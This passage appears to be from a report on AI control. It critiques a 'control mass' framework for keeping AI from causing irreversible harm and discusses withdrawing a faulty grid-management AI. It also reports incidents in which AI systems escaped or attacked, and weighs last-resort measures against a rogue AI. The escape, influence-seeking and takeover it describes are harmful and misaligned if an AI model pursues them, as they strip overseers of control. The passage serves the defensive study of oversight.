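Shu and Wei's more general rule, in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), is that society needs to ensure no system can cause irreversible harm by itself. They think nobody can prove that an advanced AI will always behave correctly, and that society doesn't need such a proof.

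They measure the power of any decision-maker, human or AI, by its "control mass":

λ × ι × ρ × φ.

An actor's control mass depends on λ, the number of decisions it makes in a given time; ι, their average impact; ρ, the number of places where they take effect; and φ, the share it can carry out that no one else can reverse in practice. The actor with the largest control mass effectively governs.

Shu and Wei then set three boundaries for AI. It may have no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control over critical resources such as weapons, energy controls or bank accounts, and no power to expand its own abilities or permissions faster than a fixed limit, ε, without outside approval. By their theorem, if AI stays within all three, a human institution always has the largest control mass.

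The boundaries are hard to apply because Shu and Wei count a decision as irreversible if reversing it has a "large expected cost", but don't say how large. Partnership on AI classifies even sending an email as irreversible, and few people would follow a rule that forbade AI to send email. An owner could set a threshold by calling a decision irreversible if reversing it would cost more than those in charge would pay. Shu and Wei accept that researchers still have to calibrate the framework for each industry.

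The limit on self-expansion has a different flaw, because it restricts how fast a system gains permissions but not how many it gains in total. Under a limit of one new permission a month, a system could gain 120 in ten years.

The theorem is also weaker than it appears. Suppose an AI makes a million reversible decisions a day, each with an impact of 1, and carries out half of them without review. Its control mass is 500,000. A board that makes ten decisions a day, each with an impact of 1,000, has a control mass of 10,000 even if nobody can overrule it. The AI has fifty times the board's control mass, though all its decisions are reversible. Shu and Wei avoid this result by comparing the two only on matters where the boundaries apply. But with that restriction, the theorem amounts to little more than the statement that if AI has no authority over certain decisions, people have it.

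The boundary on critical resources includes energy controls, so it would have required the electricity operator to keep a person between the system and the power stations. Six dispatchers who approved thousands of instructions without time to think would formally satisfy this rule, but Shu and Wei warn that people in that position have no control. The most damage came from people's decision to let the other dispatchers go, one post at a time, and none of the boundaries covers that decision.

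The proposal is more useful as a guide to what to measure. Shu and Wei suggest tracking how many actions the AI starts and how often people override it. A falling override rate could mean that the system has improved or that nobody is checking any more. The operator could find out which by slipping a few deliberately bad recommendations into the dispatchers' queue.

### When people recognise the fault too late

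An owner that discovers a fault after the reversal window has closed can often still withdraw the system gradually. Suppose the electricity operator's six remaining dispatchers, a tenth of the original sixty, can run a tenth of the grid. They take over that part at once, and six more trained people take over another tenth every two weeks (an invented and optimistic rate), so the whole grid is free of the system after 18 weeks. In the meantime the system's share falls from 90% to 10%, and customers bear the equivalent of nine weeks of the full pricing fault. Leaving the system running everywhere until all sixty dispatchers were ready would also avoid a blackout, but customers would bear the full fault for all 18 weeks.

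A phased withdrawal suits a fault that does steady, tolerable harm. It would be dangerous with a system that sought influence, because it would give the system months of warning. After the July attack, OpenAI instead paused all work in its research clusters in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of job before allowing it to resume. Pausing everything first contains the danger soonest, but an owner can do it only if it can survive without the work.

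A simpler fallback can make it faster to withdraw an AI system. The grid operator might revive the rule-based program it used years ago. That program would waste some electricity and couldn't manage the home batteries, but engineers could read every line of it. If it let each dispatcher cover three times as much of the grid, the operator would need twenty dispatchers instead of sixty. Before relying on the program, the operator should make sure that the AI system hasn't rewritten it, and run it on today's grid.

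Cutting a system off from other networks limits the damage while people prepare to withdraw it. OpenAI says the tighter security for its research, including such isolation, has caused "great cost and delays". After the September escape, an owner can't assume that isolation is complete. The electricity operator would have to leave the connections to power stations open, but it could close the developer's update channel, which would block repairs as well as faulty new versions.

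### Emergencies beyond one company

If an AI system spread beyond its owner's control, governments would have to respond, and they aren't ready. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls are essential but may not be enough. Containment may fail altogether if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Their report recommends preparing fast and flexible containment measures, considering mandatory incident reporting, and protecting whistleblowers. Governments and companies would need staff and money to do this, but no new technology.

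Even a well-prepared government would need to know what was attacking it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises built around an attack by rogue AI agents, in which participants had to identify the attacker before they could work out a response. Hugging Face also had trouble identifying its attacker in July, on a much smaller scale. Records of which organisations run large numbers of agents, and whom to call at each, would make it faster to trace an attack.

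In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three last resorts for the worst case, an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. One country could in principle attempt any of them quickly and alone. It could use high-altitude nuclear explosions to disable electronics, shut down the global internet, or deploy specialised AI to fight the rogue system.

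Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that none of the options for stopping an AI is reliable. They risk nuclear retaliation and catastrophic damage to the people they should protect. A complete internet shutdown is nearly impossible because no central point controls the network, and even an attempt could devastate the economy. A defensive AI would have to reach the same machines as its target, so its owners would need to be confident they could switch it off afterwards.
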